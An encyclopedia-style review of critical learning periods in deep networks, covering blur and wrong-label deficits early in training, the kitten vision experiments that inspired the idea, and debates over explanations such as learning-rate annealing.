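# Critical learning periods in deep neural networks

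## Critical periods in animals, and how networks are tested for them

In machine learning, a critical learning period is an early part of a neural network's training when a temporary fault in the data does lasting harm. Even after long training on good data, the network is less accurate than it would otherwise have been, or relies on different internal features. The term comes from neuroscience, where it refers to a time in early life when an animal needs normal experience for an ability to develop normally.

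Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) demonstrated the effect with blurred photographs in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. They trained a network to sort photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The idea they were testing came from research on vision, so they used blur to imitate a cataract. They first blurred every picture by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again, which destroys the fine detail. Then they switched to the sharp originals and kept training long enough for the network to settle. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes through the pictures, the finished network did much worse than one trained only on sharp pictures, making up to three times as many errors.

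### Kittens with one eye closed

In the early 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats to learn how much the cells' responses depend on early visual experience. Wiesel (1981) recalls in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* that the design was influenced by cases of children born with a cataract, who often still saw badly after surgeons had removed it and lenses had corrected the focus. Hubel and Wiesel imitated the condition in kittens by sewing one eye shut, which let in light but no shapes, and left the other eye open for comparison. Kittens deprived this way for their first three months were blind in that eye when it was reopened. The damage appeared to be in the cortex, where most cells now responded only to the eye that had stayed open.

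Mitchell and Maurer (2022), in *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited*, report that 84% of cortical cells in a normal cat respond to stimulation of either eye, but that after early closure of one eye, very few responded to the deprived eye at all. The 1963 report found that three months of closure had no effect in an adult cat, but it tested only one adult. Wiesel describes the same resistance in later experiments on adult cats and monkeys. Closing both eyes left the cortical cells far more responsive than closing one, so disuse alone cannot explain the loss. The usual inference is that connections from the two eyes compete for the same cells.

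Hubel and Wiesel closed the eye in kittens of different ages to find when they are vulnerable to damage from closure. They estimated that vulnerability starts near the fourth week of life, peaks between then and the sixth to eighth week, and ends around the third month. Mitchell and Maurer point out that the end date came from one animal. Later studies, which also used only a handful of cats, moved it to between eight months and a year. Those studies closed the eye for a constant time, as short as ten days, in kittens of different ages, so that any difference in damage reflected age, not the length of closure.

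The human counterpart is amblyopia, reduced sharpness of vision in one eye or occasionally both. It results from unclear or unequal images in childhood and persists after the optical fault is corrected. Cataracts, a squint, or a difference in focus between the eyes can cause it. Achille and colleagues put its frequency at one adult in fifty. However, Wiesel notes that people who develop cataracts as adults see normally once a surgeon removes the cataract, even after many years with it.

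Neuroscientists distinguish critical periods from sensitive periods. Knudsen (2004), in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior*, uses "sensitive period" for any limited period of development when experience affects the brain unusually strongly, and "critical period" for the cases where the effect is irreversible. By this definition, the balance between the eyes in a cat's cortex has a critical period, while the barn owl's map of auditory space has only a sensitive period. A young owl with distorted hearing or vision acquires an abnormal map, but it can acquire a normal one even as an adult if its senses are normal and its surroundings are rich enough. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, argue that closure, with the permanence it brings, is the only defining feature of a critical period.

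Permanent damage is hard to establish, however, because recovery depends on what happens afterwards. Mitchell and Maurer describe a 1974 experiment in which researchers reopened kittens' deprived eye and closed the good one for nine weeks. In kittens aged five weeks, the cortex switched over completely to the once-deprived eye, but at fourteen weeks the same treatment changed nothing. Leaving both eyes open produced some recovery, but less than closing the good eye did. An experimenter who had only tried leaving both eyes open would have concluded that more of the damage was permanent.

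The same caution applies to networks, so a critical period is defined relative to a stated protocol for later training. It is an early part of training in which a deficit lowers final performance or changes the final representation under that protocol. A deficit here means a temporary corruption of the training data or of one input, such as blur, wrong labels, or a blocked channel.

### How a network trains

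A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually passes them through a simple non-linear function. A network with many layers is called deep. The features that the layers compute from an input are the network's representation of that input. In an image classifier, the early layers tend to detect edges and textures, the later layers tend to detect larger structures, and the last layer uses these features to compute a probability for each class.

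Training begins from random weights. A loss function scores how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, and gradient descent lowers that score by repeatedly moving every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \nabla L(w)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient (the direction of steepest increase), and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the method *stochastic* gradient descent. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with the batches of 128 that Achille and colleagues used, an epoch takes about 390 updates. The learning rate usually changes during training, following a learning-rate schedule. Achille and colleagues started it at 0.05 and multiplied it by 0.97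 after every epoch.

The experiments judge a network by its test accuracy, which is measured on images that the network never trained on. Accuracy on the training images is weak evidence of how well a network has learned, since a large network can memorize them. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained two networks on all of CIFAR-10, one from random weights and the other from the weights of a network that had already trained on half of it (a warm start). Both reached maximum accuracy on the training images, but the warm-started network was less accurate on test images. A deficit could likewise lower test accuracy without affecting training accuracy.

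### Two ways to look for a critical period

Achille and colleagues used two protocols. In the one behind the blur result, which might be called the removal protocol, the deficit is present from the start and the experimenter varies when it ends:

1. Start a network from random weights.
2. Train it for $t_0$ epochs on data with the deficit.
3. Remove the deficit and train for 160 more epochs on clean data.
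4. Measure test accuracy, then repeat with other values of $t_0$.

If final accuracy falls as $t_0$ grows, early training on bad data causes damage that 160 clean epochs do not undo. But this design confounds the timing of a deficit with its length, because a deficit that ends later has also lasted longer. If a network does worse with $t_0 = 80$ than with $t_0 = 40$, the reason may be when the extra forty epochs of bad data occurred, or only that the network had more of them in total.

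The sliding-window protocol separates timing from length, much as the experiments with constant closure did in kittens. The network trains on clean data up to epoch $t$, then on data with the deficit for a fixed number of epochs $k$, then on clean data again. Achille and colleagues mostly used $k = 40$. They define the network's sensitivity at epoch $t$ as the resulting rise in final test error:

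$$S_k(t) = \text{error with the deficit from } t \text{ to } t+k \;-\; \text{error without it}$$

Plotting $S_k(t)$ against $t$ shows when the network is vulnerable. A curve that starts high and falls towards zero indicates a critical period, whereas a flat curve would mean that forty bad epochs do the same harm whenever they occur.

Other experiments have adapted these designs. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, blurred only one of a network's two inputs, which is closer to closing one eye, and then trained the network for 180 epochs on clean inputs. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, replaced the sliding window with two fixed windows in one of their models, blocking one of two processing pathways either for the first 15 epochs or from epoch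 100 to epoch 115.

The 2022 experiments measured both accuracy and how strongly each unit in the final representation depends on each input. The second measure is useful because a network could keep its accuracy and still have the deficit in its representation. Similarly, people with a squint can do most visual tasks well, because either eye alone supplies enough information, even though their cortical cells have come to respond to one eye or the other rather than both.

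In the removal protocol, the control is a network with $t_0 = 0$, which trains only for the 160 clean epochs. It has the same design as the deficit network and sees the same number of clean images, so a shortage of good data cannot explain a gap between them. However, the deficit network trains for longer overall. If its blur lasts 100 epochs, it trains for 260 epochs in total, compared with the control's 160.

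*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025), which replicates the blur experiment, therefore also compares the deficit network with one trained only on clean images for the same total number of epochs. If this network does as well as the 160-epoch control, long training is harmless in itself. Neither comparison equalizes the learning rate when clean training begins. Under the 0.97 schedule, the rate falls to about a twentieth of its initial value by epoch 100, and this difference matters a good deal.

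### Why a lasting effect is surprising

Biologists usually attribute the end of a critical period to biochemical changes in the maturing brain. A network has no such chemistry, and every weight remains adjustable until the last update. The bad data can affect later training only through the current values of the weights, so after the deficit ends, the network is training on good data from an unusual starting point.

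In the simplest kind of learning problem, the starting point washes out. Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs and minimizes the squared error. Its loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the loss surface never passes below the surface. A convex loss has no inferior valleys to get stuck in, because any point where the gradient vanishes is a global minimum. Grosse, in *A Toy Model*, a set of lecture notes, works out exactly what gradient descent does here. With the axes turned to line up with the surface's directions of curvature, each weight after $k$ updates is

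$$w_j^{(k)} = w_j^* + (1 - \alpha a_j)^k \,\bigl(w_j^{(0)} - w_j^*\bigr)$$

where $w_j^*$ is the best value, $w_j^{(0)}$ the starting value and $a_j$ the curvature in that direction. A deficit phase can affect the outcome only through $w_j^{(0)}$. As long as $\alpha a_j$ lies between 0 and 2, the factor in front of the starting error shrinks exponentially. With $\alpha a_j = 0.1$, a hundred clean updates cut that error to less than one part in 30,000.

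The one exception is a weight with zero curvature. The training data do not constrain it, so gradient descent never moves it from its starting value. Linear regression then has many solutions that fit the training data equally well but may differ on new inputs, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights. So even in a convex problem, the result can depend on history if the data do not determine a single solution.

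Linear regression also learns from each input separately if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled. Kleinman and colleagues show in their 2022 paper that the gradient for each weight then depends on that weight alone. Disabling one input for a while therefore doesn't change what the model learns from the others. Adding a second layer without a non-linear function leaves the model able to express the same predictions. But the two layers' weights now multiply each other, so the loss is no longer convex, and what the model learns from one input depends on the others.

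Deep networks have non-convex losses, so training from two different starting points is not guaranteed to give equally good results. Early training on blurred images could therefore do lasting damage, but there is little reason to expect it. Blurred photographs of cats and ships still show cats and ships and are still correctly labeled, and practitioners routinely pretrain networks on one dataset before training them on another because pretraining tends to help.

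The warm-start experiments directly compare the two kinds of problem. Ash and Adams trained models on half of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it, and compared them with models trained on all of it from random weights. For logistic regression, a one-layer classifier with a convex loss, accuracy on held-out images was 39.6% with the warm start and 40.5% without, a gap they do not consider significant. For an 18-layer network trained by the same method, accuracy was 51.7% with the warm start and 56.2% without. The images in the first half were sharp and correctly labeled, and all of them were used again in the second round.

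## Blurred images early in training

The network in the blur experiment was an All-CNN, a plain stack of convolutional layers. Each unit in a convolutional layer responds to one small patch of the layer's input, and the layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. Shrinking a CIFAR-10 picture to 8 by 8 pixels leaves a sixteenth as many pixels, which is enough to preserve broad patches of color and the rough outline of the object.

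In the version Achille and colleagues posted in 2017, the network misclassified about 6.4% of the test images if it never trained on blurred images, and more than 18% if it trained on them for the first 140 epochs. Every network in that version then trained on clean images for 300 epochs. In the version published in 2019, the networks had only 160 epochs of clean training after the blur, and the error again rose up to threefold, so the extra clean training seems to have made little difference.

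Blur does the most harm while the network is improving quickly. In a control run, test error drops steeply at first and then flattens. In the sliding-window version of the experiment, forty epochs of blur did the most harm when they began around epoch 30, while the control's error was still dropping steeply. They did less harm at the very start of training and almost none once the control's error had flattened. The learning-rate schedule probably explains some of this late resistance, because the rate is by then too low for forty epochs of blur to move the weights very far, regardless of what the network has learned.

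### Upside-down pictures and pure noise

Blur makes the task harder, so the loss of accuracy might come from any kind of difficulty early in training. To check this, Achille and colleagues repeated the removal protocol with other deficits. Turning every picture upside down did no lasting harm, and even networks trained on inverted pictures for more than 100 epochs recovered quickly once the pictures were upright. Consistently swapping the class labels had no lasting effect either.

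An upside-down ship has much the same edges and textures as an upright one, so a network can keep most of what its early layers compute and change how the later layers combine it. Blur removes the fine detail that the early layers would normally learn to detect. Achille and colleagues concluded that a critical period depends on the kind of deficit, and that deficits that leave the low-level structure of the images intact don't produce one.

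The researchers also tried depriving the network of pictures altogether. They replaced the pictures with random noise and kept the labels, because a network that receives the same blank image every time soon finds a trivial solution and then cannot train on anything else. With noise, the network could lower its training loss only by memorizing which pattern went with which label. This deficit caused a smaller lasting drop in performance than blur did, and its critical period was longer.

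It is surprising that early training on blurred images does more harm than early training on noise, since a blurred ship still carries a good deal of information about ships and a noise pattern carries none. According to the paper, a network trained on blurred images learns, falsely, that images have no fine structure. A network trained on noise learns very little about images, so it has less to unlearn.

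The filters in the first layer fit this account. Many of them respond to rapidly varying patterns after training on sharp pictures, but all are smooth after training on blurred ones. If the blur ends too late, they stay smooth throughout the later training on sharp pictures. This correlation shows that the early layers failed to learn fine detail, but not that this failure explains the whole loss of accuracy.

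Pawlak has since run the removal protocol with seventeen standard image corruptions on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. At a moderate strength, changes in brightness or color saturation did not reduce accuracy. Fog, snow and several kinds of blur lowered it by less than two percentage points. Pixelation, JPEG compression and glass blur, which scrambles the picture locally, lowered it by more than two. So the harmful corruptions are mostly those that disturb spatial structure.

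Pawlak compared pixelation, Gaussian blur and added Gaussian noise at increasing severities. After 140 deficit epochs, noise caused the largest loss of the three at severity five, the top of the standard scale, but the smallest at an extrapolated severity of nine. Noise that strong presumably hides most of the picture, making it more like the pure noise of the original experiment. So a partly legible picture can do more harm than an illegible one, as one would expect if the damage comes from what the network learns during the deficit. Blur is evidently not the only corruption that can have this effect.

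### Ruling out simpler explanations

The loss might also have a more ordinary cause, either the network's design or the training method. Achille and colleagues varied both, and each variant helps test a particular explanation.

One possible explanation for the critical period was vanishing gradients. Training calculates the gradient for an early layer by multiplying through all the layers above it, and in a deep network the product can shrink almost to zero. The early layers, which need to learn fine detail, would then barely change after the blur ended. Two results together are good evidence against this explanation. First, ResNet-18 has shortcut connections that carry gradients past intermediate layers, so it should suffer less from this problem, but its critical period was sharper than the All-CNN's. Second, when blur continued to the end of training, the gradients reaching the first layers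 in the last epochs were, if anything, larger than in a run without blur.

Convolution was another possible cause, because it forces a network to use the same filters everywhere in the picture. The test used a fully connected network with five hidden layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. It learned to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Blur produced a critical period in this network too, so the effect doesn't require convolution or natural photographs. The network also trained without weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights), so weight decay isn't necessary either. Convolution could still change the size of the effect.

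The most serious rival explanation is annealing, the practice of lowering the learning rate during training. Blurred images may lead the network to a poor solution, and by the time sharp images arrive, the updates may be too small to get it out. But Achille and colleagues found that networks recovered from upside-down images under the same falling schedule, so a low learning rate does not prevent every recovery. They also found a critical period when they held the learning rate constant, although on a longer time scale.

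Neither reply settles the matter. Recovering from inverted pictures may require smaller changes to the weights than recovering from blur. The constant learning rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting value, and the annealed schedule doesn't fall to that level until around epoch 130. The test therefore kept the rate low throughout. It shows that a critical period can occur without a falling rate, but larger updates after the blur might still have repaired the damage. Pawlak found that resetting the rate removes most of the loss.

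A short calculation shows how much the schedule restricts recovery. If clean training begins at epoch $t_0$ and continues forever, the learning rates of all the remaining epochs add up to

$$\sum_{s=t_0}^{\infty} 0.05 \times 0.97^{s} \;=\; 0.05 \times \frac{0.97^{t_0}}{0.03}$$

For a network without a deficit, this total equals about 33 epochs at the starting rate. With $t_0 = 60$ it equals about five epochs, and with $t_0 = 140$ less than half an epoch. The total is only a rough guide to how far the weights can move, because the size of the gradients also matters. But 160 clean epochs account for 99% of the total, which would explain why 300 did no better. The description "even after long training on good data" is true of these experiments if training is measured in epochs, but much less so if it is measured by the size of the updates.

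The critical period looked similar when Achille and colleagues replaced stochastic gradient descent with Adam, which rescales each weight's updates using running averages of its recent gradients. Stronger weight decay, however, made the critical period longer and less sharp. They attribute this to decay slowing the network's convergence and limiting how far the higher layers can change to compensate for the deficit, which pushes the lower layers to learn new features.

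Depth had the clearest influence. Adding convolutional layers increased the damage from blur, while shallow networks showed no critical period. The depth comparison used a constant learning rate of 0.001 so that the annealing schedule would not interact with the number of layers. Kleinman and colleagues later found the same trend in networks with two inputs, where a temporary deficit in one input did more lasting harm in deeper networks. This fits the idea that later layers come to rely on what the early layers learned first, though the trend by itself would also fit other explanations in which deep networks are harder to retrain.

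### Larger pictures and other kinds of training

The images in CIFAR-10 and MNIST are tiny, but a dispute about infant eyesight led to a test on somewhat larger ones. Vogelsang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that newborns' blurry vision helps them learn to recognize faces. To support this, they trained a network on blurred faces before sharp ones, and it recognized faces over a wider range of blur than a network trained only on sharp ones. In *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) objected that the advantage came from seeing both kinds of image, not from the order. A network trained on a random mixture of blurred and sharp faces did even better.

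They then tested the effect of order directly, using 100-by-100-pixel photographs of 438 people. One network trained for 500 epochs on the mixture. Another first trained for 250 epochs on faces so blurred that people could hardly tell them apart, then for 500 epochs on the mixture. Despite the extra training, the second network was less accurate across the whole range of blur in the test pictures. This is useful confirmation because the experiment is close to the removal protocol but comes from a different research group and uses a different dataset and network. However, the learning rate was again 0.001, so it is unclear whether larger updates would have removed the difference.

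Experiments with bigger collections of photographs have mostly found little lasting harm. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, trained a 50-layer network on ecoset, a collection of photographs in more than 500 everyday categories. The blur was strong at first and faded to nothing over 50 epochs. With color pictures, averaged over ten runs, networks that started on blurred images ended up about as accurate as those that did not, and with grayscale pictures they ended up slightly more accurate. The grayscale benefit depended on the training settings and was less apparent when a schedule controlled the learning rate.

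Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, removed the blur in steps over the first 40 of 60 epochs, using 224-by-224-pixel photographs in 16 classes. The finished network behaved much like one trained on sharp pictures throughout, and tolerated blur only slightly better. By the time all the pictures were sharp, the learning rate had fallen to a hundredth of its starting value. Under the annealing explanation, that is a bad time to start learning fine detail, so the network had presumably learned most of it while the blur was fading.

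The best evidence on transformers comes from research on training with less computation. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and learns how strongly each patch should influence the others, instead of sliding filters over the picture. In *EfficientTrain++*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained one on ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They filtered out the finest detail for the first part of training, then switched abruptly to the original pictures. Without filtering, the network reached 80.3% accuracy. With filtering for the first 150 of 300 epochs, it reached 80.1% to 80.6%, depending on the filter's strength. The worst result was 79.4%, with the strongest filter applied for the first 225 epochs.

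The deficit was mild, so these figures are weaker evidence against a critical period than they appear. A network trained on filtered pictures for all 300 epochs still reached at least 78.3%, so the filter cannot have removed much that the task required. For comparison, a CIFAR-10 network trained only on strongly blurred pictures can misclassify two thirds of the sharp test images.

Wang and colleagues also found that networks learn coarse structure first, even when fine detail is available. Early in ordinary training, filtering fine detail out of the test images did not reduce accuracy; the network came to depend on that detail only later. Blur in the first few epochs therefore removes detail that the network would hardly have used yet. That may be why, on CIFAR-10, blur does the most harm when it begins around epoch 30.

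In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and colleagues (2025) challenge the original conclusion more directly. They blur the images during the first fifth of training, reduce the blur in stages, and then keep mixing some blurred images with the sharp ones until the end. They argue that this early deficit is beneficial overall because it makes the network more robust to noise, bad weather and other corruptions absent from training. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average error on corrupted images fell from 25.0% to 18.8%.

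However, error on clean pictures rose in every network they tried. For the same ResNet-18, it rose from 5.2% to 6.9%. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet-100, a 100-class set of full-sized photographs, it rose from 11.0% to 16.0%, though that comparison used only one run. Raj and colleagues accept that the critical-period hypothesis holds for accuracy on ordinary pictures, but they disagree over whether the loss matters if the network gains robustness in return.

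It is also doubtful that the early deficit is what produces the robustness. In one of their comparisons, a fifth of the pictures were blurred throughout training, with no blur-only phase at the start:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Error on clean pictures | Error on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures only | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| One fifth blurred throughout | 6.2% | 18.0% |
| Blur first, then mostly sharp | 6.6% | 17.6% |

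Nearly all of the gain and more than half of the downside appear without any early deficit. This agrees with Katzhendler and Weinshall's finding that, for faces, the mixture of pictures mattered and starting with blur did not help.

Raj and colleagues also trained a network on strongly blurred pictures for 20 epochs, then switched abruptly to sharp ones for 180 epochs. Its error on sharp pictures was 20.2%, although such a short period of blur did little damage in the original experiments. Raj and colleagues attribute the error to the network forgetting what it had learned from blurred pictures, but it is not obvious why that would make it worse at recognizing sharp ones. The result needs replication before it can be strong evidence for either side.

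The severe loss has good support for small images and some support for medium-sized ones. On large photographs, the experiments either faded the blur gradually or used a mild filter. None combined strong blur with an abrupt end, so these studies don't show whether the original result would hold for large photographs, particularly with transformers.

Researchers have also looked for critical periods in federated learning, where many devices train a shared network without pooling their data. Each device trains a copy on its own data, and a central server averages the copies after every round. In *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning*, Yan, Wang and Li (2021) simulated 64 devices with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. As the deficit, they limited each device to part of its images at first, for example 30%, and restored the full set later. If they restored it only after about round 20,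 final accuracy was clearly lower, however long training continued.

The effect persisted at constant learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003, both below the annealed runs' starting rate of 0.01. Changing the weight decay had little effect on the shape of the curve, although it had altered the critical period in the blur experiments. The two deficits may well harm the network in different ways. The devices' images were sharp and correctly labeled from the start, so this experiment more closely resembles a warm start on half of CIFAR-10 than a cataract.

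## Wrong labels early in training

A deficit can also corrupt the labels while leaving the pictures sharp. Wrong labels contradict the task itself, but they don't always do more harm than blur. In one experiment the network recovered almost at once, while in another it lost 29 percentage points of test accuracy. The harm depends largely on whether the wrong labels follow a consistent pattern, because that determines what the network must learn to fit them.

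### Swapped class names

The network that Achille and colleagues trained recovered from consistently swapped class labels as readily as from upside-down pictures. With swapped labels, every cat might be labeled a ship and every ship a truck throughout the deficit.

The last layer shows why. It gives each class $c$ a score

$$s_c(x) = w_c \cdot \phi(x) + b_c$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from picture $x$, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the last layer's weights for that class. If the labels call cats ships, the network learns for "ship" the weights it would otherwise have learned for "cat". Exchanging those weights would correct the predictions without any change to $\phi$. The features should be as good as the control's, since telling cats from ships takes the same features whatever their names. Achille and colleagues likewise argue that correcting the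 names requires no radical restructuring of the network's connections.

Gradient descent, however, adjusts all the layers at once rather than exchanging the weights directly, so a correction could disturb the earlier layers while the last one adapts. One correction evidently does little damage, but hundreds may do more. Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, showed networks a million images one at a time and reshuffled the class names after every 2,500. They measured plasticity as the share of the loss on an example that a single update removed. Most of the training methods they compared lost no plasticity on CIFAR-10, but most did lose plasticity on EMNIST, which has 47 classes of handwritten digits and letters.

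### A random label for every image

If every image has its own random label, the features that cats share don't help predict the labels of cat images. The network can fit the labels only by memorizing something peculiar to each image. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that standard image networks can fit random labels perfectly, with the same training settings used for true labels.

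In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) used such memorization as a deficit. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels in each copy, and gave each copy its own random label. Two nearly identical pictures of one ship could therefore have different labels, which forced the network to rely on tiny differences. After the network had fitted these labels as closely as it could, they trained it on the original images with the true labels.

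The damage depended on how they trained it in this second phase. They tried plain stochastic gradient descent and three common additions to it: weight decay, data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images), and momentum, which adds a running sum of past gradients to each step. These are the test accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs:

| Training on true labels | From random weights | After random labels |
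|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With weight decay and augmentation | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

All of these networks classified nearly every training image correctly, so only generalization suffered. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison between plain training and training with all three additions across four architectures and four datasets. Plain training lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy, with the largest loss on CIFAR-100, while training with all three additions always came close to the accuracy it reached from random weights. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) reused the method and again obtained networks that generalized poorly, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

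How far the weights moved suggests an explanation. Starting from random weights, plain gradient descent moved the weights of ResNet-18 by about 95% of their final size. Starting from weights trained on random labels, it moved them by only 21%. Liu and colleagues conclude that gradient descent changes the memorizing network just enough to fit the true labels. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so the weights barely change and much of the memorizing solution remains.

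Weight decay provides such a reason. At a learning rate of 0.1, the decay that Liu and colleagues used shrinks every weight by 0.005% per update. Over the 150 epochs at that rate, this would reduce an inherited weight to about a twentieth of its value unless gradients from the loss maintained it. Augmentation presumably helps because the shifted pictures no longer match the details that the network memorized. Momentum may help mainly by enlarging the steps, since at the usual setting of 0.9 a steady gradient produces steps ten times as large. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a very large learning rate might also rescue plain gradient descent. But 0.1 is already twice the starting rate of the main blur experiment, so the drop in performance here does not come from a learning rate that had decayed before training on good data began.

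The experiment shows that starting with random labels does lasting harm, but not that early training is especially vulnerable, because Liu and colleagues never introduced the random labels partway through a clean run, as a sliding-window experiment would.

### What memorization leaves behind

Random labels do not ruin everything a network learns from images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on 20,000 randomly labeled CIFAR-10 images. They then replaced its output layer, rescaled the other weights to their original size, and trained it on 25,000 different images. Because these images were new, their labels did not conflict with any the network had memorized.

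After a first phase with five random classes, the network learned the real labels faster than one starting from random weights. With fifty random classes and slightly larger initial weights, it learned them more slowly. Its final test accuracy was lower in both cases, so the benefit was mainly faster learning. Maennel and colleagues noted the lower accuracy but did not investigate it. They trained these networks with momentum, which had almost eliminated the loss of accuracy in Liu and colleagues' experiment. However, they used about a tenth of the learning rate and no weight decay or augmentation.

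Maennel and colleagues trace the faster learning to the early layers. They prove, for idealized inputs, that training on random labels makes the first-layer filters vary along the same principal directions as the image patches. Those directions don't depend on the labels, so they remain useful when the labels change. To test this, the researchers replaced a small network's trained filters with random ones that had the same covariance. The new filters reproduced nearly all of the speedup.

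The slower learning seems to come from the later layers. Their units had become so specialized that many output zero for almost all of the new images. In these networks, a unit that outputs zero receives no gradient, so it stops learning. In a small network with the same problem, widening one layer from 64 units to 1,024 reduced the slowdown. Maennel and colleagues suggest that this early specialization may help explain critical periods in general.

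Other measurements also show memorization in the network's later layers. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests whether an extra output layer, attached at different depths, can predict a random label for each training image. The extra layer could predict almost none of the labels from the first layer's features, but many from those of later layers. Umar, Tezoh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* that training on random labels can leave a network's features less informative than those of a network with random weights.

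Pretraining on random labels does not always lower accuracy. Maennel and colleagues found that it slightly raised accuracy on held-out images in one configuration of VGG16 on ImageNet, with 500,000 images in each phase, though they ran this configuration only twice.

### Partly wrong labels

When only some labels are wrong, a network can learn the real classes before it memorizes the wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports this in fully connected networks. At epoch 5, the network predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabeled images when 20% of the labels were wrong, and for 83% when 80% were wrong. By epoch 200, it had memorized at least 96% of the wrong labels at every noise level.

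A network can learn the correct classes from mostly wrong labels because the correct label can still be the most common one for each class. If there are ten classes and 80% of the labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly, 20% of cat images are still labeled "cat" and only about 9% have each of the other labels. The features that cats share therefore still predict "cat" better than any other label. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives the same order of events mathematically for a two-layer convolutional network. The network first fits the correctly labeled examples and learns features that generalize. It begins to memorize later, once the loss on those examples is small and the gradient favors details specific to individual images.

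Brief partial noise should then do little lasting harm. Umar and colleagues found that even when moderate noise lasted throughout training, large networks learned hidden features about as informative as those learned from clean labels, and most of the damage was in the last layer. Retraining that layer might repair it, much as with swapped class names, but the researchers did not go on to train on clean labels.

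Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did make that switch, after much longer deficits. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 epochs. In one version, every label was wrong at the start, and they corrected a fixed number after each epoch until all were right at epoch 1,000. In another, they did the same but also redrew the remaining wrong labels at random every epoch. All the networks then trained on correct labels for the last 1,500 epochs.

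The control network misclassified 14.8% of the test images. Test error was 19.2% after early training on fixed wrong labels and 16.8% after early training on wrong labels redrawn every epoch, although training error stayed near 0.2% in every case. The higher error with fixed labels is consistent with memorization doing harm, but memorizing particular wrong labels cannot fully explain the results, because a network cannot memorize labels that change every epoch. The difference between the control and the redrawn labels is only two points, with a reported spread of 0.7 on each figure, so it is worth replicating.

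Igl and colleagues next trained a fresh network to imitate a damaged network's predictions on the training images, without using the true labels. The fresh network reached the control's accuracy, so the damaged network's predictions were good enough to learn from, and the fault was in how it had learned to produce them.

A gradual correction did not prevent this damage. Igl and colleagues' networks had no trouble fitting the training labels, but they generalized less well from them. Gradual change does seem to prevent a different kind of damage, in which networks become less able to fit new labels. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) gave the same images one set of random labels after another. They found that networks stayed able to fit new labels for much longer if each set blended slowly into the next. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout*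 (2025) reports that training accuracy on MNIST gradually declines when the changes are abrupt.

### Why half-useful features can do more harm

Igl and colleagues propose that a network tends to reuse features it already has, which they call legacy features, instead of learning better ones. If the old features are useless for the new data, the network replaces them, and if they are excellent, reusing them does no harm. Reuse should do the most harm when the features are useful but mediocre.

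To test this, they trained networks for 700 epochs with a fixed fraction of the data corrupted, then for 800 epochs on clean data. Between the phases, they froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on clean data to measure how useful the existing features were. Final accuracy after the clean phase hardly suffered when this retraining gave a test accuracy of only about 30%, but it dropped markedly when the retraining gave about 60%. The good recovery from nearly useless features is also evidence against inactive units as the main cause here, since a network whose units had stopped learning should have recovered badly.

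In Igl and colleagues' test, the wrong labels that left the network with the least useful features were not the most harmful. The same pattern appeared with images, where blur did more damage than pure noise. These results complicate the simple rule that early wrong labels do lasting harm when they force memorization or destroy useful features. The rule does correctly account for harmless wrong labels, such as swapped class names.

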